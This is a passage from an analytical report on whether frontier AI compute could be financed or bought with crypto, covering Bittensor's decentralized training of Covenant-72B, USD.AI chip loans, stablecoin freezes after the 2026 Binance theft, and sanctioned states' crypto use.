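But USD.AI can only lend what people deposit, and deposits have grown much more slowly. cryptonewz (2025) reported about $345 million of USDai in circulation in October 2025, so the total rose by about 42% in ten months. At that rate, deposits would take more than nine years to reach $26 billion. Recent loan growth came largely from lending deposits that had been idle.

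USD.AI's interest rate may be too low to attract deposits much faster. It was offering 13–17% in October 2025, but by June 2026 depositors were earning about 8% because chip loans made up less than half of the reserves, according to CoinGape's *USDai Crosses $20M in Yield Paid as GPU-Backed Loans Grow*. The article gives a projection of 11% as lending grows. Borrowers would then have to pay at least 11%, compared with the 9% that IREN pays on its Mackenzie loan. Companies that can borrow from a private credit fund would have little reason to use USD.AI, so USD.AI will probably continue to serve smaller borrowers.

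Some of those borrowers also raise money in regulated markets. Sharon AI, an AI cloud company, said in the filing for its stock market listing that USD.AI was its main source of debt.

### How Bittensor pays for training

Bittensor's software creates half a unit of its coin, TAO, every 12 seconds, or about 1.3 million TAO a year. This is half the rate before December 2025. The new coins go to people who contribute to AI projects.

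Each project is a subnet with its own task and rules. TAO owners deposit coins with the subnets they favor and receive those subnets' tokens in exchange. Subnets that attract more deposits receive more of the new TAO (BlockEden.xyz, 2025).

In March 2026 the price of TAO rose from $180 to more than $332, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). A year of new coins would be worth $237 million at the lower price and $436 million at the higher one. Bitcoin has lost about a third of its value since then, so the December figure for TAO may well be below $237 million. Only some of the new coins fund model training, since many subnets do other things.

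The largest training run on Bittensor, measured by computing used, produced Covenant-72B in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how strangers could train it together over the internet:

1. Each contributor needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and keeps a complete copy of the model.
2. The contributor trains that copy for 30 steps on assigned text, then compresses the resulting changes more than 146-fold and uploads them.
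3. A program called a validator tests some of the uploads by checking how much each one improves the model's predictions on samples of text. If an upload helps more with random text than with the assigned text, the contributor gets a negative score, because this suggests copying.
4. The best uploads go into the next version of the model, and the scores help determine who earns coins.

Anyone with the hardware could join the run. *ImportAI 449* (2026) counts about 20 contributors, while BlockEden.xyz counts more than 70, perhaps because people joined and left during the run. Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the cost of eight B200s at about $50 an hour. Twenty contributors each using eight B200s would therefore spend a total of about $1,000 an hour, or $8.8 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the yearly cost of a frontier cluster.

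A common estimate of the computing used to train a model is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × pieces of text

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and trained on 1.1 trillion words or parts of words, which works out to about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 1,000 times as many. The gap to the newest models is probably larger, because companies rarely disclose these figures.

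Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Import AI describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

Of these cases, Bittensor comes closest to settling its payments in crypto. It has no lender that could refuse a project and no single buyer to investigate. But contributors have to buy or rent B200 GPUs, usually with dollars, so most of them presumably sell their coins on an exchange. The training run also depended on Cloudflare, an ordinary US company, because contributors exchanged their uploads through storage accounts there.

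Covenant AI, the team that built Covenant-72B, sold about $10 million of TAO and left Bittensor within six weeks of announcing the model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). An investor who wanted a cluster would have no contract to hold such a team to its plans.

### Whether coin-funded training could catch up

Supporters of decentralized training make a technical argument, a cost argument and an argument from past growth. The technical argument seems fairly strong. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that trains models this way, argues that no fundamental obstacle prevents volunteers from training AI together over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also concludes that decentralized training is probably feasible at frontier scale. But spreading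 a training run over eight sites can waste about a third of the computing, and a run over 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing to get the same result.

The cost argument is weaker. Cruz's team, also on Bittensor, splits a model across older chips so that each contributor needs only one. Sixteen A100 chips, enough to hold one copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, rent for about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for eight B200s. But at Nvidia's rated speeds, the eight B200s do about 3.6 times as much calculation, so the A100s cost over 40% more for the same work. Cruz hopes to use spare chips at discounts of up to 90%, which could reverse this result, but the team has not yet shown that it works at this scale.

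Cruz's test model, Orion-100B, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less computing. The team stopped the run after about two days because of the cost, having spent only about $2,900 to rent 48 chips at $1.25 an hour each. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a demonstration in May 2026 involved a model with 176 billion parameters across four sites. These parameter counts don't by themselves show progress toward the frontier, because a model also needs a very long training run to become useful.

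Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest projects that train AI models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier models. If both trends held, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will hold and does not expect the internet projects to catch up this decade.

Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how far such projects could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, could have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's size in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining machines and sites are worth about $30 billion, nearly enough for a gigawatt of AI computing. The machines can't train AI, but they show that strangers can build up a huge amount of hardware without a central organiser if they earn a coin for it.

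Bitcoin pays out much more in new coins than Bittensor does, but still not enough to fund a frontier cluster. A year of new bitcoin is worth $7.6 billion at the December 6 price, and a frontier cluster costs $8.5 billion a year. For Bittensor's new coins to cover that cost, TAO would have to trade at about $6,500, nearly 20 times its March level, and every new coin would have to go to a single project.

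A successful model could raise the price of TAO and help pay for the next model. TAO rose about 90% around the launch of Covenant-72B, and the higher price added roughly $200 million to the yearly value of new coins. But contributors would need to sell most of the coins they earn to cover their expenses, so other people would have to buy them, and a falling price would shrink the budget just as quickly. Bittensor also periodically halves the number of new coins, and the price then has to double to keep the budget the same.

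Training on Bittensor has not kept up the 20-fold pace since Covenant-72B. At that pace, someone there would complete a run of about 10²⁵ operations by March 2027. The project that took over Covenant AI's subnet started again in April 2026 with a model of only 0.9 billion parameters, though its leader has promised a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily (2026). Contributors compete to improve the current best model, and whoever holds the lead earns all the subnet's rewards. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* (2026) reports that the contest ran for 70 days, until August 10, and produced a model with 10 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Covenant-72B.

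## What freezes and seizures show about spending crypto outside banks

Bittensor can create coins to pay the people who train its models, but nobody can pay for a frontier cluster that way. A cluster could be paid for in crypto only if chip makers, builders and power companies accepted billions of dollars in coins or stablecoins, and if nobody stopped the payments. Stablecoin issuers have shown that they can stop transfers within an hour. Bitcoin is much harder for governments to stop, but nobody is publicly known to have used it to buy AI chips on a large scale.

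### How an issuer freezes stablecoins

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. The issuer controls a list of blocked addresses, and the program rejects any transfer from an address on that list. The owner of a blocked address still has the private key, and the tokens still appear on the public ledger, but the owner can't send them.

Most requests to freeze tokens come from police, prosecutors and courts, though issuers can also act on their own. Since December 2023 Tether has voluntarily blocked addresses that belong to people on the US sanctions list, while Circle generally waits for a legal order. The compliance company AMLBot estimated that Tether froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025 and Circle about $109 million.

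The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, requires issuers to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens, and to obey lawful orders to do so. An order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and be open to challenge by its target. If an offshore issuer ignores an order, the Treasury Department can declare the issuer noncompliant, and US exchanges must then stop trading its tokens.

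Spending one's own money on computers is legal, so a buyer who had committed no crime would have some protection from a freeze. The US government would need a legal ground to order one, such as sanctions, a breach of export controls or a new law on AI. But it could easily find the tokens, because a buyer with $38 billion of USDT would own about a fifth of all USDT in circulation.

### Why nobody can freeze bitcoin in the same way

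Bitcoin has no issuer and no list of blocked addresses. A transfer is valid if the right private key signed it, and if one miner refuses to process it, another can do so and collect the fee.

Some other coins are easier to seize. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has a committee with emergency powers. After a large theft in October 2026, the committee moved about $30 million of coins out of the thieves' wallet without the private key.

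To stop someone from spending bitcoin, a government has to get the private key or wait until the owner deals with a company it can regulate, such as an exchange, custodian, stablecoin issuer, broker, bank or chip seller. These companies miss a lot of suspicious transfers. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that an address at Binance had received more than $700,000, almost all from accounts at Coinbase. The US Treasury has linked that address to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. A $1 billion chip order would presumably attract more attention, but only if the companies involved were checking.

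### The theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. They took most of it in about 20 minutes, and Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, according to Reuters (*Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*, The Korea Times, 2026). Two companies that trace crypto put the theft slightly higher, at $6.36 billion (TRM Labs, *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*, 2026) and $6.4 billion (Chainalysis, *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit*, 2026). Both companies and the US government blame North Korea, which denies involvement.

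| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 29, 20:05 | The thieves start to empty Binance's wallets |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971 million USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| October 30, 00:30 | The total frozen reaches about $2.7 billion |
| November 12 | A US court order bars anyone from moving about $1.1 billion of the stolen USDC |
| November 23 | US prosecutors sue to take ownership of that USDC |

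The October times are from TRM Labs, as reported in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The November dates are from court filings described in Marquez's *Binance Hack* (2026).

Of the stolen money that was stopped, issuers froze nearly all on the first night. By November 23, just over $2.9 billion had been frozen, seized or returned, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). That is about 46% of the stolen money, up from 42% less than five hours after the theft began. Other counts are similar. Binance put the total at around $3 billion on the first morning, according to Martin's *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (2026). Elliptic, another tracing company, estimated 44% a week later, according to Basis Desk's machine-written article *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of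 Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

The figure would have been much higher if the thieves had taken only stablecoins. According to Novaknown, issuers froze about $2.66 billion of stablecoins on the first night, but the thieves moved at least $730 million before it could be frozen. Freezes therefore stopped at most four fifths of the stolen stablecoins, and almost none of the bitcoin and ether.

The thieves also took a 12% loss to escape, exchanging about $325 million of stablecoins for ether worth $285 million. The same percentage loss on a $38 billion cluster would be $4.7 billion, although someone who wasn't rushing to convert stolen money would surely get a better price.

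TRM Labs estimated that the thieves still had roughly $2.4 billion, mostly more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. They spent little of this at first. Elliptic found the stolen bitcoin and the main ether holdings unmoved on November 7, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that about $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack on November 22. If the thieves kept the same coins until December 6, falling prices would have cost them more than Circle's first freeze did and left them with about $1.5 billion, enough for about 39 megawatts of AI computing.

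Recovering the frozen money is much slower than freezing it. Circle can block the addresses but can't take tokens out of them, so it has agreed to issue new USDC to the US government if a court approves the forfeiture. Other people can claim the money first, and a court in Abu Dhabi has issued its own order. Binance told CBS News on October 30 that it had begun to recover assets, but more than three weeks later it had not confirmed how much it had received (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, 2026). This delay would not help someone trying to buy a cluster, because a freeze stops the purchase even if the courts take years to decide who owns the tokens.

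The response to a purchase of AI chips may not be as fast. Binance noticed the theft and had a strong reason to alert the issuers. A chip purchase has no victim to report it, so a government might learn about it only after months of payments. But the government would also have much longer to act, since a frontier cluster takes around two years to build. If the buyer paid in equal monthly amounts over that time, a freeze after one year would still block half of the money.

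The theft also gave a rare indication of how much an exchange can spend without using its customers' coins. Binance said it had set aside about $6.34 billion of company money to cover the losses. That amount would have paid for 167 megawatts of AI computing.

### Bybit and the Prince Group

Thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). Almost all of it was ether. About a week later, exchanges and other companies had frozen only about $43 million, and investigators eventually lost track of more than $1 billion.

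| Case | Amount | Share stopped | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.36 billion in many kinds of token | 42%, later about 46% | First freezes in under an hour |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion, almost all ether | 3% | About a week |
| Prince Group, October 2025 | 127,271 bitcoin, then about $15 billion | All of these coins | Probably years |

Novaknown argues that victims of the Binance theft did better than Bybit's because so much of what they lost was in tokens with an issuer, not because of a better response. The role of issuers is convincing, since no issuer can freeze ether. But it is harder to rule out the effect of a better response from only two thefts, because companies and police may also have learned from Bybit.

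The Prince Group case shows that governments can sometimes take bitcoin from an owner who uses no custodian. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Cambodian group's chairman, with running investment scams that relied on forced labour. They also announced that the government already held 127,271 bitcoin from wallets whose private keys Chen had kept himself. The coins would have paid for almost 40% of a frontier cluster at the time, and were worth $5.9 billion at the December 6, 2026 price.

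Prosecutors did not explain how the government got the keys. The data company Arkham had traced nearly the same coins to a December 2020 theft from LuBian, a group of bitcoin miners. After the theft, the coins barely moved until mid-2024. Some security researchers think LuBian's software created keys that were too easy to guess. If so, the seizure depended on an unusual mistake, and a careful owner would be safer than Chen was.

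A government that knows who and where the owner is can also arrest them or demand the keys in court. Someone who buys a gigawatt of computing has to sign contracts, take delivery of the chips and run a very large building, so they are much easier to find than an anonymous thief.

### What sanctioned states have managed to move

The best evidence that regulators' power is limited is that Russia, Iran and North Korea have all continued to use crypto despite US sanctions.

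A7A5 is a Russian stablecoin worth one rouble, issued by a company in Kyrgyzstan and backed by deposits at Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank. Chainalysis counted more than $93 billion of A7A5 transactions in the coin's first year, even though the United States sanctioned its issuer in August 2025. That is an average of almost $8 billion a month, more than three times the average monthly value of the equipment that came into service at Colossus 2. The difficulty of moving large sums without Western banks is therefore probably not what prevents someone from building an AI cluster and paying for it in crypto.

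But transaction totals measure turnover, and a buyer needs a stock of money. If traders pass the same $1 million back and forth 100 times, turnover is $100 million, but there is still only $1 million to spend. A7A5 tokens in circulation were worth only about $500 million in late 2025, so the average token changed hands nearly 200 times in the year. A7A5 also depends on a bank, although the US government can't give that bank orders.

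Iran's central bank bought at least $507 million of USDT, according to Elliptic's January 2026 analysis of leaked documents. In June 2025 Tether froze about $37 million at addresses linked to the bank, about 7% of the $507 million. The case shows that a sanctioned central bank can buy and use a freezable stablecoin for months, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could safely keep $38 billion in one for two years.

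By public counts, North Korea has stolen the most crypto. A group of UN member states put its thefts from January 2024 to September 2025 at $2.837 billion, according to The Daily Hodl's *North Korea Steals $2,837,000,000 in Bitcoin and Crypto in 21 Months* (2025). In April 2026, TRM Labs put the country's thefts since 2017 at more than $6 billion, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026), and it raised the figure to $12.8 billion after the Binance theft. Even if North Korea had kept every coin and lost nothing to freezes, its nine years of thefts would have paid for only a third of a frontier cluster.

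| | Widely quoted total | What it counts | Money available at one time | Share of $38 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A7A5 | $93 billion | Every transaction in about a year | About $0.5 billion in circulation | 1.3% |
| Iran's central bank | $0.5 billion | Known purchases of USDT | At most about $0.5 billion of this USDT | 1.3% |
| North Korea | $12.8 billion | Thefts since 2017 | $1.5–2.4 billion from Binance; older proceeds unknown | 4–6%, plus older proceeds |

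The A7A5 row covers a whole market with many owners, so no single buyer could spend even that $500 million. The Iranian and North Korean rows count only coins that investigators have linked to the two governments.

These countries have also found some sellers who will take crypto. The same UN member states reported that North Korea used stablecoins to trade military equipment and raw materials such as copper. Many suppliers could provide copper, but only a few companies make chips suitable for a frontier cluster, and they have much more to lose by dealing with a sanctioned buyer.

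### Whether chip makers and builders accept crypto

No maker of advanced AI chips is publicly known to accept crypto for large orders. Company filings and press reports about IREN, Core Scientific, Northern Data and USD.AI's borrowers don't seem to describe any chip seller itself taking coins or stablecoins. These are likely places to look, because the companies either come from the crypto industry or borrow from it.

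Dell, which sold IREN $5.8 billion of chips and equipment, accepted bitcoin on its US website between 2014 and 2017. One customer used it to buy about $50,000 of servers, less than a hundred-thousandth of IREN's order. Coinbase handled the payments and converted them to dollars, so Dell didn't have to hold any bitcoin. Businesses that advertise that they accept crypto often work this way. The buyer pays in coins, but the payment still goes through a regulated company and a bank before it reaches the seller.

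The largest hardware orders settled in bitcoin appear to be for mining machines. In 2025, American Bitcoin, a US mining company, agreed to buy roughly $314 million of machines from the manufacturer Bitmain and pledged bitcoin toward the price. Bitmain's customers all earn bitcoin, and it knows the market well. The order shows that a manufacturer can accept bitcoin for hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment.

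An AI chip maker would gain little by doing the same, because it already has plenty of customers who pay in dollars. If it had received $1 billion of bitcoin on the afternoon of December 2, 2026 and kept it until early on December 6, it would have lost about $270 million. Selling the coins at once would avoid that risk but involve a bank again. A US company also can't sell to a sanctioned buyer or ship chips in breach of export controls, even if it is paid in crypto.

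Stablecoins would protect the seller from price changes, and a US-licensed one might in time become an ordinary way to pay a large bill. But a token that a large company would feel safe accepting would probably come from an issuer that obeys US orders, so the buyer would lose the independence that was the reason for using crypto. Sellers face some risk of a freeze too. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that issuers froze some wallets that the hackers did not own. A chip maker that accepted tokens with a criminal history could ship the chips and then be unable to use the payment.

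Builders and power companies have less international business to protect, and a government could force local ones to accept coins, though it could not force a chip maker in another country to do so. El Salvador required businesses to accept bitcoin from 2021 but dropped the requirement in 2025 as a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

Even people who buy AI chips illegally have used banks. In December 2025 US prosecutors said that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in breach of US controls. The company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. One case can't show how smugglers usually pay, and bank records may have helped investigators find this one.

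### What the record leaves out

The same problem affects all evidence from enforcement, because successfully hidden payments never appear in it. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, which means that the cases available for study differ from the missing ones.

The bias has little effect on estimates of the share of stolen money that issuers stop. Binance and Bybit knew how much they had lost, so the record also includes the 54% and 97% that was not stopped. A large exchange would struggle to hide a theft of billions of dollars from customers who want to withdraw.

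The undercount is much larger for trade between willing parties, where neither side has a reason to report the payment. Tracing companies can count only the addresses they have linked to a person or government, so their totals for Iran and North Korea are closer to minimums than to estimates of everything those governments own. The companies also sell tracing services to police and exchanges, so they benefit when customers think crypto crime is widespread and traceable.

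The missing cases probably include some purchases of AI hardware. Someone could have used stablecoins to buy a few hundred chips from a reseller without leaving any public sign of how the seller was paid. A private purchase as large as Crucible Capital's 576 chips would not normally make the news.

A secret purchase of a whole frontier cluster is far less likely to have gone unnoticed, because Epoch AI can find large data centers regardless of how the owner paid. Only a few sites have reached a gigawatt, and well-known companies own or rent them.
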